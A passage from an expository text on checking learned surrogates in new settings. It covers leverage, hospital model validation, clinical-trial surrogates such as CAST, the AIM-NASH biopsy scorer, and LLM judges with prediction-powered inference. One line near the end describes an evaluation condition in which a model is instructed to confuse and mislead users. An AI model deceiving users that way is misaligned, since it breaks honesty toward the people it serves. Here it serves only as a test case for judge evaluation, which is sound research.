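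A hypothetical boiler model has two inputs, fuel flow and steam output, and is fitted to 100 cases. The inputs correlate at 0.95, because a boiler that burns more fuel normally makes more steam. The model has three coefficients, so the leverage cut-off is 9/100 = 0.09. If both inputs are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the leverage is 0.03. If fuel flow is 1.5 above and steam output is 1.5 below, it is 0.91. Checking each input's range separately would accept both pairs of readings, because every value is within its range. Only the second pair exceeds the leverage cut-off, and it may mean that the boiler is leaking or a meter has failed.

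The cut-off is a convention. If the true relation is a straight line with constant noise, the standard deviation of the error for a new case is proportional to √(1 + h), where h is the leverage. At a leverage of 0.09, it is only 4% larger than the standard deviation of the noise alone. A linear model would therefore remain quite accurate well beyond the cut-off if its assumptions held there. Caution is needed because the training data contain few or no cases in that region to test those assumptions.

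*Near-infrared calibration* routinely uses leverage. A grain merchant shines near-infrared light on a sample of wheat and estimates its protein content from how much light it absorbs at hundreds of wavelengths. Because there are more wavelengths than training samples, the matrix XᵀX has no inverse, so chemists first summarise each spectrum in a few components and calculate leverage from those. They also check how much of the new spectrum the components fail to reproduce. An ingredient absent from the training samples may add a peak that the components don't capture, so the leverage stays low and only this second check can detect it. The merchant can send any flagged sample to the laboratory and add the result to the training data, which extends the domain where new samples have appeared.

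Toxicologists use leverage for models that estimate how poisonous a chemical is from its structure. Regulators are interested in these because they can reduce animal testing. In 2004 the member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, agreed on five principles for judging such a model. It should have:

- a defined endpoint, such as the concentration that kills half the fish within four days;
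- an unambiguous algorithm;
- a defined applicability domain;
- suitable measures of fit, robustness and predictive performance;
- an explanation of the mechanism, if possible.

The principles don't require leverage, but it is a common way to meet the third. Developers often plot each chemical's residual against its leverage. A training chemical with high leverage and a small residual is also suspect, because it may have pulled the fitted line towards itself.

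Leverage can miss unfamiliar cases even when the relation is stable, because it measures distance from the centre of the training data and does not account for gaps within it. If a plant collected its training data only at low and high load, a case at medium load would have the lowest leverage, although no training case resembles it.

More importantly, leverage depends only on the inputs, so it cannot detect relation shift. Many organic chemicals poison fish roughly in proportion to how well they dissolve in fat, and a model with fat solubility as its only input works well for them. Acrolein reacts chemically with the fish's tissues and is far more toxic than such a model predicts. A chemical like this can have exactly the average fat solubility of the training set, and therefore the lowest possible leverage, while the estimate is badly wrong. The OECD's fifth principle gives some protection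 because a toxicologist who knows how the model's chemicals act can exclude the reactive ones. Zhang's check on input ranges missed the unfamiliar surfactant because it, too, used only the inputs.

### One broad validation or many local ones

Industrial practitioners take for granted that a model needs checking where it is used, but in medicine this is disputed. Much of the medical literature treats external validation as the decisive test of a prediction model, and critics have mainly complained that too few developers do it. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *All models are local* that external validation is the wrong test. They point out that researchers often choose the external dataset because it is available rather than because it represents the intended users.

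Youssef and colleagues' main example is a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems, but later studies found 0.60 to 0.64. Epic has since said it will fit the new version to each hospital's patients. Youssef and colleagues also cite a test of a mortality model on data from 179 American hospitals, in which differences between hospitals were universal and significantly affected the model's performance.

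They expect the problem to be worst for models with *operational inputs*, such as the time of a blood test, which describe how a hospital delivers care rather than the patient's biology. They would want to know how a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given how much patients and care differ.

They propose *recurring local validation*, a practice they take from software companies:

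1. Before adopting a model, the hospital tests it on its own past records.
2. It then runs the model in "silent mode", in which the software records its outputs without showing them to staff, and compares them with what happened to the patients.
3. It adjusts the model to the local data if necessary.
4. It repeats the comparison for as long as the model is in use, and updates the model when performance falls.

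Step 3 may need little data. In one cited study, researchers adapted a general model of patient deterioration to COVID-19 using data from the first few weeks of the pandemic.

A compromise would be to repeat external validation only when a new population differs enough from the original. Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed measuring how similar an external dataset is to the training data. Youssef and colleagues welcome this but reply that medicine has no validated measure of similarity between populations, and that two hospitals with similar patients can still differ in equipment and routines. The tests of input-distance warnings partly support their objection, because distance distinguished some groups of cases but missed changes in the relation between the inputs and the quantity being estimated.

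The case for local checks is strong, but Youssef and colleagues' own example counts against their further suggestion that external validation may not be necessary. Studies outside Epic's original three health systems exposed the sepsis model's poor performance. One such study can warn every hospital that is considering a model, whereas under a purely local system each hospital would have to discover the same fault for itself. Independent researchers also have less reason to interpret a mediocre result generously than a vendor or a hospital that has already paid for the software.

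They also include little about the data and staff time that local validation requires. Suppose a hospital has 50 sepsis cases in a quarter and the model detects 40 of them. The detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 69% to 91%, so the hospital could easily miss a real decline of ten percentage points. Narrowing the interval to five points either way takes about 250 cases, or more than a year of data, and by then the model or the patients may have changed again. Someone also has to decide from the records which patients really had sepsis, and many small hospitals don't have the staff for this, though large teaching hospitals may.

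An emission model is much easier to check than a sepsis model. Nine runs of 21 minutes take little more than three hours, the testers can choose when to do them, and the plant's response to the estimate does not alter the gas they are measuring. A hospital can avoid influencing the outcome only by running its model in silent mode, with the alerts hidden from doctors. Once doctors see the alerts, a correct warning may lead them to give antibiotics early and prevent the sepsis, and the warning will then be recorded as a false alarm. Local checks are most practical for surrogates that estimate a present quantity. For example, a hospital that doubts its kidney equation could measure iohexol clearance in a few dozen of its own patients within weeks.

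External validation is also difficult because researchers need access to records from several hospitals, with compatible definitions and permission to use them. The result may be out of date by the time it is published. If every hospital then adjusts the model, the published result no longer describes the version any of them uses.

A broad study can show whether a model is worth considering and how much its performance varies between hospitals, while a local check shows whether it works in one hospital now. Hospitals could get both kinds of evidence from their local checks if they followed a common protocol and published the results before adjusting the model. A small hospital with too few cases to judge the model alone could then start from the range of results elsewhere and use its own data to estimate where it falls within that range.

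## Clinical trials: surrogates that must hold under treatment

A hospital can check its kidney equation within weeks, but the outcome that matters in a drug trial may be five-year survival. Researchers therefore often judge the drug by a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, and rely on earlier evidence that the surrogate predicts the outcome.

In a clinical trial, the treatment itself is the new setting, even if the patients exactly resemble those in the earlier data. Paracetamol lowers a fever without curing the infection, so a lower temperature is weaker evidence of recovery in someone who has taken it. Other drugs improve the surrogate but harm the patient in a way the surrogate does not reflect. In both cases, treatment changes the outcome that goes with a given surrogate value, and data from untreated patients cannot reveal this relation shift.

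### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. People with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing the beats saved lives.

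The trial recruited people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour on a portable recorder. Staff first gave each patient one or more of three drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Only patients whose extra beats were suppressed by a drug entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already responded well on the surrogate measure. Of the first 2,309 recruits, 1,727 (75%) qualified.

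The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide in 1989. According to Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

The trial continued as CAST-II with moricizine alone. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that the investigators changed the entry rules to enroll patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmia, for example those within 90 days of a heart attack. CAST-II also ended early because more patients were dying on moricizine. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that patients on the drugs had arrhythmias and episodes of poor blood supply to the heart about as often as patients on placebo, but died from them more often. Counting extra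 beats cannot show whether a drug makes these events more deadly.

Doctors may then have made the opposite mistake. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended CAST's result from heart attack survivors to people with other heart conditions, such as diseases of the heart muscle, without direct evidence. A trial that measures the real outcome doesn't need a surrogate, but its result may still not apply to other kinds of patients.

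### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call it a *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves a surrogate that normally goes with better outcomes, yet harms patients. In the invented example below, extra beats disappear in 80% of patients given a drug and 20% of untreated patients. The risk of death is 2% for patients without extra beats and 5% for those with them. The last row adds a hidden effect of the drug that raises every treated patient's risk by four percentage points.

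| 1,000 patients in each row | Deaths among those without extra beats | Deaths among those with extra beats | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 4 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 44 |
| Drug, if it acts only on the beats | 16 of 800 | 10 of 200 | 26 |
| Drug, with the hidden effect | 48 of 800 | 18 of 200 | 66 |

A researcher who looked only at the last row would still find that 6% of patients without extra beats died, compared with 9% of patients with them. The surrogate predicts death within each group, but using it to judge the drug leads to the wrong conclusion.

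The paradox can also occur when a drug acts only through the surrogate. Suppose a drug raises a blood marker by 1 point in 90% of patients, for whom each point adds a month of life. In the other 10%, it lowers the marker by 2 points, and each point lost shortens life by ten months. The average marker level rises by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points, but average survival falls by 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1 months, even though a higher marker is better for every patient.

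Several papers prove conditions under which the surrogate paradox cannot occur. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, point out that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a surrogate that fails them may still be safe. Researchers usually check the conditions in a completed trial, where they already know whether the drug helped or harmed, but they need to know whether the paradox will occur in the next trial, which measures only the surrogate.

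### The Prentice criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Researchers usually check this with four criteria:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

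The drug with the hidden effect meets the first three criteria but fails the fourth, because among patients without extra beats, 6% of those taking the drug die, compared with 2% of those on placebo.

Few surrogates capture all of a treatment's effect, so later statisticians calculated the *proportion explained*:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect among patients with the same surrogate value / total effect)

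If a drug lowers deaths by 4 percentage points overall and by 1 point among patients with the same surrogate value, the surrogate explains 75% of the effect. Calling this a proportion is misleading because it can be negative or exceed 100%. For example, the drug with the hidden effect raises deaths by 2.2 points overall and by 4 points among patients with the same surrogate value, which gives −82%.

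The fourth criterion is also hard to establish. A small trial may find no remaining difference because it has too few patients to detect one. Comparing people with the same surrogate value also undoes some of the randomisation. Someone who still has extra beats on an effective drug may have a more damaged heart than someone who has them on placebo, so the two groups can differ in risk even if the drug has no other effect.

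Above all, the criteria require outcome data for the specific treatment. A surrogate that meets the criteria for one drug can fail for another, because the second drug may have different side effects.

### Comparing effects across many trials

*Meta-analytic validation* tests whether a treatment's effect on a surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome across trials. Researchers collect completed trials that measured both, calculate the treatment's effect on each, and check whether trials with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. This differs from testing whether patients with better surrogate values live longer. Patients with more extra heartbeats were more likely to die, but CAST showed that a drug's effect on those beats did not predict its effect on deaths.

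Suppose past trials of cancer drugs follow the line

survival gained = 0.5 × delay in tumour growth

with a scatter between trials of 1 month (one standard deviation). A new drug delays tumour growth by 3 months. The predicted gain in survival is 1.5 months, but the 95% range is 1.5 ± 1.96, or about −0.5 to 3.5 months. If the scatter is normally distributed, there is a 7% chance that the drug shortens life. The delay would have to be almost 4 months for the whole range to lie above zero.

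This calculation treats the line as known. In practice there may be only ten or twenty trials to estimate it from, and each estimated effect has random error. Because both effects are measured in the same patients, their errors tend to move together, which can create a correlation across trials even if the true effects are unrelated. Meta's check of its revenue model, described earlier, used the same design but could draw on many past experiments on one platform, which few drug researchers can do.

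The past trials may also all have tested similar drugs, and a line fitted to chemotherapy trials may not hold for a drug that works through the immune system. *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) adds that a surrogate can work in one subgroup of patients and fail in another, for example when their tumours have different mutations. A single line fitted to all patients would not show this difference.

Since 1992, the FDA has granted drugs accelerated approval on the basis of surrogates, on condition that companies later confirm the benefit. Hsiao and Parast cite the leukaemia drug imatinib as a success. The FDA approved it because it improved patients' blood counts and reduced their abnormal cells, and later studies confirmed that it prolonged survival. Li and Wei count 31 cancer drugs and nine other drugs that have lost an accelerated approval, with 25 of the cancer drugs losing it since 2020.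 These counts can't give a failure rate without the total number of approvals, and some companies may have given up an approval without completing the confirmatory trial.

### The surrogate index

A trial that measures several early outcomes can combine them. Susan Athey and co-authors proposed the *surrogate index*, a model of the final outcome fitted to other data, such as health records. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, describe the steps:

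1. In the records, estimate the expected outcome for each combination of baseline characteristics and early outcomes.
2. In the trial, calculate this expected outcome for every patient.
3. Subtract the control group's average from the treated group's average.

For example, records might show that 10% of kidney patients need dialysis within five years if their kidney function falls only slightly in the first year, and 30% if it falls sharply. In a new trial, the fall is slight in 70% of treated patients and 50% of controls. The predicted dialysis rates are 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16% with the drug and 20% without it, so the estimated effect, available after one year instead of five, is a reduction of four percentage points.

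The result depends on two assumptions in addition to randomisation:

- *Surrogacy:* patients with the same baseline characteristics and early outcomes have the same expected final outcome with or without the treatment. This is Prentice's fourth criterion, applied to several early outcomes at once. It fails if the drug slowly damages the kidneys in a way that does not show in the first year.
- *Comparability:* the relation between early and final outcomes is the same in the records as in the trial. It fails if the records come from a time when patients received worse care after the first year.

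Both failures are relation shifts. When surrogacy fails, the relation differs between treated and untreated patients, and when comparability fails, it differs between the records and the trial. Adding more early outcomes makes surrogacy more plausible, because fewer of the drug's effects can bypass all of them, but it doesn't help with comparability if later care has changed.

### New methods for carrying a surrogate to another population

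Three methods from 2026 differ in how they deal with this problem and in what they return when the data cannot show whether the surrogate is safe.

*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with one randomised trial that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. The method needs only baseline characteristics from the new population. It assumes pure input shift, meaning that patients with the same recorded characteristics would respond to treatment in the same way in both populations.

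Even under this assumption, the trial cannot show how well the surrogate tracks a drug's effect on individuals. That effect is the difference between a patient's outcome with the drug and without it, and researchers only ever see one of the two. They face the same gap for the surrogate. Liu and colleagues therefore consider every relation between the treated and untreated results that their model allows, and choose the weight β for the surrogate that does best in the worst case. With a single surrogate, its usefulness is

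U = 2βc − β²G

where c is the average product of the individual effects on the surrogate and on the outcome, and G is the average squared effect on the surrogate. U measures how much the surrogate reduces the squared error compared with ignoring it. To keep the example simple, fix G at 2:

- If the data allow c to be anywhere from 1 to 3, the best weight is 0.5, and U is at least 0.5.
- If c could be anywhere from −1 to 3, any positive or negative weight might make the estimate worse. The best weight is then 0, and so is U.

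When the data leave open whether the surrogate points the wrong way, the method returns a value near zero. Such a value is a reason not to rely on the surrogate, but it doesn't show that the surrogate is bad. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that this caution makes the method predict less well when the surrogate is good. They illustrate the method with the change in kidney function over 18 months as a surrogate for the change over two years, a fairly easy case because both measure the same quantity six months apart. The method also transfers results for a treatment already tested in the first trial, so it cannot show whether the surrogate is reliable for a new drug.

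Hsiao and Parast use several completed trials and allow the relation between surrogate and outcome to vary between them. They fit an average curve of the outcome against the surrogate for the treated and control groups separately, and estimate how much the curves vary from trial to trial. They then draw perhaps 500 plausible pairs of curves for a new trial and use each pair, with the surrogate values measured in that trial, to calculate a treatment effect on the outcome. If 40 of the 500 effects are negative, the estimated probability of harm is 8%. They call this the *resilience probability*, a confusing name because a low value is good.

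If past trials varied widely, the simulated effects spread out on both sides of zero and the probability moves towards 50%, so a user can see that the evidence is weak. But like the adjustment by Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues, the method needs more than three or four past trials, and the new trial must resemble them. It could not have predicted CAST's result without earlier trials that had recorded deaths on similar drugs.

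Margueritte and colleagues want a formula that a trial can use directly in place of the outcome. They reject the surrogate index for this purpose because it includes baseline characteristics, which regulators generally do not accept in a trial endpoint. Researchers also use those characteristics to decide who enters the trial, so they could manipulate the estimated effect. A *plug-in surrogate* instead uses only measurements taken after treatment begins, and researchers fix its formula before the trial.

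A formula can match a treatment's average effect on the outcome and still be a poor surrogate. If a drug lowers the death rate by 4 percentage points and raises some marker by 2 units, multiplying the marker by −2 reproduces the effect on deaths, even if the marker has nothing to do with survival. Margueritte and colleagues instead look for the formula for which the treatment's effect on the surrogate best matches its effect on the outcome in each type of patient. They can learn it from two separate datasets, such as an early trial that recorded the treatment and the markers, and health records that contain the markers and the outcome. In simulations and on data from a real experiment, one of their two methods produced surrogates that predicted the treatment's effect better than established methods did.

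The method assumes surrogacy and comparability, and that the treatment affects the markers in the same way in the new trial as in the earlier data. If no formula matches the effects well, the remaining error is large and can serve as a warning. But the method gives no such warning if the drug has a direct effect on the outcome, because its estimate of the true effect assumes there is none. It also gives no warning if the drug acts through something unmeasured that the markers only partly reflect.

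### AIM-NASH, a model that scores liver biopsies

The surrogates discussed so far are easy to measure. In some diseases, experts have to judge the surrogate by eye, and a learned model can estimate their judgement. The trial then depends on how well the model's score predicts the expert's score and how well the expert's score predicts the patient's outcome.

Metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, formerly NASH) is a severe fatty liver disease that can lead to cirrhosis, liver cancer and death. These outcomes usually take years to develop, so trials rely on biopsies instead. Pathologists score fat (0–3), inflammation (0–3), ballooned (swollen) cells (0–2) and *fibrosis*, or scarring (0–4, where 4 is cirrhosis). Trials commonly count an improvement of at least one fibrosis stage as success. Because pathologists often disagree, trials may have two read each biopsy and a third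 resolve any differences.

PathAI's AIM-NASH estimates these scores from scanned slides. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes its two sets of neural networks. The first set, trained on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists, labels each point of the image as fat, scar tissue and so on. The second set, trained on scores from ten pathologists, turns the resulting map into scores. During training it also estimated each pathologist's tendency to score high or low, and the finished tool leaves those tendencies out of its scores.

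The European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted its opinion in February 2025, and the FDA (2025) accepted the tool that December, calling it the first AI drug development tool it had qualified.

### The evidence for the first link

The main study used 1,501 biopsies from trials of three drugs: obeticholic acid, pegbelfermin and semaglutide. None of these had supplied the training slides, so the study was a test on new treatments as well as new patients. The reference was the score of an expert panel. PathAI measured agreement by *weighted kappa*, which gives partial credit for near misses:

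weighted kappa = 1 − (average difference in score / average difference expected by chance)

If two readers differ by 0.5 stages on average and chance alone would give 1.25, kappa is 0.6. The table shows agreement with the panel.

| Feature | One pathologist without the tool | One pathologist with the tool | The tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
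| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

PathAI had to show that using the tool reduced agreement by no more than 0.1. The tool met this standard for all four features and clearly improved agreement on inflammation and ballooning, but made almost no difference for fat and fibrosis. Results were similar before and after treatment began for the two drugs with biopsies from both times. This comparison matters because a drug could change how tissue looks in a way that causes the model to make errors.

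The comparison with a single pathologist was fairly easy. EMA points out that one pathologist using AIM-NASH is meant to replace a panel, so the tool's agreement with the panel matters more. In an additional analysis, AIM-NASH agreed with the reference panel somewhat less than a second panel did, though still within the 0.1 margin.

Another test measured the tool's consistency. When staff scanned the same slides on three days with one scanner, the tool gave the same score 93% to 96% of the time. With three scanners of the same model at different sites, this fell to 85% to 91%. Pathologists reading the same slides agreed with each other 45% to 70% of the time. Consistency is useful in a trial that compares biopsies taken a year apart, but it does not establish accuracy, since a tool that gave every slide a score of 2 would be perfectly consistent.

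The tool had trouble with early fibrosis in the main study. Kappa for separating stages 0 and 1 from the rest was 0.497 with the tool and 0.539 without it, and the confidence interval for the difference extended below the −0.1 limit. Only 18% of the slides used to train the fibrosis score were at these stages. But in an earlier study of 607 biopsies, the tool alone did better than single pathologists (0.661 versus 0.573), so it is uncertain whether the tool is weak on early fibrosis.

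AIM-NASH also placed more patients in stages 2 and 3, which MASH trials often recruit. Compared with single pathologists, it identified 9.3 percentage points more of the patients the panel had put in those stages, but correctly excluded 8.6 points fewer of the others. A trial using it instead of a single pathologist would probably admit more patients a panel would have excluded.

### What the pathologist can overrule

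Both regulators present AIM-NASH as an aid. According to the FDA, pathologists remain fully responsible for the final interpretation and can accept or reject the tool's scores. The procedure that EMA describes gives them less discretion. A pathologist who differs from the tool by one point still accepts its score, and the slide goes to a second pathologist only if the difference is two points or more. Pathologists can also reject a slide because of its quality or because it shows another disease.

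In the main study, pathologists differed from the tool by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in less than 2%, so the tool's score stood in most disagreements. A difference of one fibrosis stage can decide whether a patient counts as having responded to the drug. Because the pathologists changed so little, the scores in the table agree with the panel almost equally well with and without their review.

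This also explains why pathologists using the tool agreed almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.91 to 1. They were mostly confirming the same score, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the score is right. EMA advises drug companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect changes when they use the tool's scores instead of the human ones for rejected slides. Doing the same for the one-point disagreements, which are far more common, would be at least as useful.

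### The context of use

A regulator accepts a tool like this for a stated *context of use*, which resembles an applicability domain with legal consequences. EMA accepts AIM-NASH as an aid to a single central pathologist in phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials, both for choosing patients and for judging results based on biopsies. Its limits are fairly narrow:

- The laboratory must scan the slides with one model of scanner, the Aperio AT2.
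- The opinion covers only the current, locked version. A major change may require a new qualification, and companies must document even minor changes when they apply for approval of a drug tested with the tool.
- It does not cover ordinary patient care, or use without a pathologist.
- It does not cover the later trial endpoint of progression to cirrhosis, although the tool recognised stage 4 about as well as pathologists did.

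The scanner rule addresses one known source of shift but does not remove it, because consistency fell between sites even when they used the same model of scanner. Staining also varies, and some slides in the validation studies were several years old and faded. EMA warns that the performance of such models can decline as patients and procedures change, and says that nobody has found a satisfactory way to manage this. PathAI plans to keep comparing the tool with expert panels during trials, including extra cases of early fibrosis.

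### The untested second link

PathAI also applied AIM-NASH, without a pathologist, to biopsies from completed drug trials. In a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, 26% of treated patients and 7% on placebo no longer had the disease by AIM-NASH's scores, close to the central pathologist's 25% and 6%. In a trial of pegbelfermin, the drug's benefit was statistically significant by AIM-NASH's scores but not by the pathologist's. In a semaglutide trial, AIM-NASH's scores showed a clearer relation between dose and response, but smaller effects at the lower doses.

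The EMA finds these results reassuring because the changes went in both directions, which suggests that the tool does not systematically favour drugs. The results also show that a trial's success can depend on the choice of scorer. A more consistent scorer could have detected a real effect of pegbelfermin that disagreement among human scorers had hidden, or the significant result could be due to chance. More biopsy scores cannot show whether the drug helped patients live longer or avoid liver failure.

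The qualification tested the link from the model to the expert score, but not whether a drug that improves the score also improves the patient's life. Trials with expert panels have to assume that too. The tool's clear gains were in inflammation and ballooning, but EMA's reference list includes a 2015 study by Angulo and colleagues that, according to its title, found fibrosis to be the only biopsy feature associated with long-term outcomes. Even for fibrosis, an association between patients does not show that reducing the score with a drug will prevent deaths. Extra heartbeats were also associated with death, and the CAST investigators learned how the drugs affected survival only by counting the deaths in both groups.

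## LLM judges checked against costlier labels

Just as AIM-NASH estimates the score that pathologists would give a slide, an LLM judge estimates what an expert or a user would think of an AI system's answer. The developer gives a language model the question, the answer and grading instructions, and the model returns a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two common forms. In *pairwise comparison*, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In *single-answer grading*, it gives each answer a score, for example from 0 to 100. Pairwise comparison is better at detecting small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single scores are more likely to shift if the developer replaces the judge.

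According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers also use judges' verdicts to filter training data and to reward models during training. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts evaluate answers to executives' decision problems, describes a difficulty with human grading besides its cost: adding newer models later becomes impractical because the organisation loses access to the experts who graded the earlier ones.

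The judge is a learned surrogate, although its makers usually trained it for general use rather than to predict a particular expert label. The target quantity is the label an expert would give, and the new setting is usually another AI system. A relation shift can occur even when two systems answer the same questions. A judge score of 80 can mean a good answer from one system and a mediocre answer from the other if the judge overrates the second system's writing style.

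### Known biases

Researchers can measure a judge's bias by taking pairs in which one answer is known to be better, adding a misleading feature such as padding to the worse answer, and counting how often the judge still chooses correctly. For position bias, they swap the order of the two answers and count how often the judge picks the same one. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses both kinds of measure.

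*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases. GPT-3.5-Turbo was most susceptible to answer length, followed by position. Stronger models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were still highly susceptible to several biases. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini strongly preferred whichever answer came second. With a Llama judge and a fixed number of comparisons, an uncorrected ranking recovered 50% of the true top entries. Choosing the comparisons more cleverly recovered only 51%, because it just estimated the wrong ranking more precisely. Correcting for the judge's bias alone recovered 61%, and doing both recovered 82%.

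The examples in a judge's instructions can also bias it. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) gave a judge sample verdicts on answers to questions about videos. When most of the samples were "yes", the judge became more lenient, but mostly "no" samples did not make it correspondingly stricter. The paper tested only one set of samples per dataset at each level of imbalance. The judge agreed poorly with people throughout (kappa of 0.17 to 0.36, compared with 0.69 between the human annotators).

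Developers can correct a known bias, for example by averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders of the answers, but they can't list every bias in advance. A labelled sample measures the judge's total error, whatever its causes.

### Correcting the average

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many judge scores with a few costly labels:

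estimate = average judge score on all answers + average residual on the labelled answers

Suppose a system has given 10,000 answers, and experts mark a random 200 of them as acceptable or not.

- The judge accepts 80% of all the answers.
- Among the 200 labelled answers, the judge accepts 158 and the experts accept 140, so the average residual is (140 − 158) / 200 = −0.09.
- The corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.09 = 0.71.

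The correction is unbiased no matter how bad the judge is, because the average residual in a random sample differs from the average residual in all 10,000 answers only by chance. If the judge accepted every answer, its average would be 1.00, the average residual would be −0.30, and the estimate would be 0.70, the same as from the labels alone. Unlike reweighting old cases, this method requires no assumption about the type of shift, because the labels come from the new setting.

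The costlier labels have to come from a random sample of the answers being evaluated. Labels for last year's system, or only for answers that users complained about, measure the judge's bias on those answers, which may differ from its bias on the full set. If some answers were more likely to be selected than others, weighting can correct for this as long as the selection probabilities are known. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most such work on AI evaluation assumes a sampling scheme that does not depend on earlier results. It extends the method to rankings in which earlier votes determine which systems people compare next.

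Using the judge reduces the number of expert labels needed if the residuals vary less than the labels themselves. In the example, the judge was too lenient on 22 of the labelled answers and too strict on 4, so the residuals have a variance of 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the experts' labels. The 200 labels combined with the judge are therefore about as informative as 340 labels without it.

A judge can also make the estimate worse. If a system is right 90% of the time and a judge approves 90% of its answers at random, the judge has no average bias and agrees with the labels on 82% of answers, but the differences between its scores and the labels have twice the variance of the labels themselves. The standard remedy is to give a less informative judge less weight, and this judge would get none. With the best weight and unlimited judge scores, n labels give the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²)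 labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this saving is small when the judge is no better than the system it judges. Their theorem covers right-or-wrong scores and random sampling. If the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right, then ρ² is at most 0.5. No unbiased method can then reduce the number of true scores needed for a given precision by more than half, however many judge scores it uses.

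Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge makes 100 mistakes. At best, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers, and all its mistakes are rejections of right answers. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, and each label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If its mistakes are split evenly between rejecting right answers and approving wrong ones, each label is worth only 1.25.

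Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbots' answers. Each ground-truth label combined with the judge's labels was worth less than two ground-truth labels alone, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of fixed answers raised this value somewhat, and brought it slightly above two for a system five percentage points less accurate than the judge.

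The limit is looser when the judge is better at its task than the system is. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system can reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of four. Such a judge is realistic where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where developers have enough data to train a specialised judge.

Actual savings can be far below the limit. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's verdicts with about 55,000 human choices between two chatbots' answers and found 68% agreement. If there were no ties and each side won half the comparisons, ρ would be about 0.37, and 1,000 human votes combined with the judge's verdicts would give about as precise an estimate as 1,155 human votes alone. Some of the disagreement probably comes from people's own inconsistency, which no judge could predict.

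A judge that usually agrees with experts can still rank systems incorrectly. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with experts 85% of the time. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with this level of agreement could still score one system 15 points too high and another 15 points too low. The agreement rate alone therefore guarantees the right order only for systems more than 30 points apart, and leading systems often differ by only a few points. When Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, supplied the answer key used to score ten leading models, their ranking changed greatly.

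### Causal Judge Evaluation

Prediction-powered inference requires new labels for every system. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried to reuse one set of labels for several systems. Their method adapts the surrogate index of Susan Athey and co-authors, but uses a few labels from each new system to check the comparability assumption.

They took 4,961 questions that users had asked on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. Five systems answered all of them:

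- the *base system*, Llama 3.3 70B;
- the same system with a different random seed;
- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B;
- the base model with a different instruction, which told it to imagine parallel universes and choose the response that would help the user most;
- the base model with an instruction to confuse and mislead the user.

The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, which scored every answer from 0 to 100 (rescaled to 0–1). The costly labels were scores from GPT-5, which received the same grading instructions and cost about 16 times as much. The procedure has four steps:

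1. Obtain costly labels for some of the base system's answers.
2. Fit a curve f that predicts the label from the judge's score and the length of the answer. Including length allows the curve to mark down long answers if the judge overrates them.
3. Apply the curve to the judge's scores for another system, and average the results.
4. Label a random sample of that system's answers and test whether the mean residual, label minus f, is zero. If it isn't, refit the curve for that system or refuse to report a score for it.

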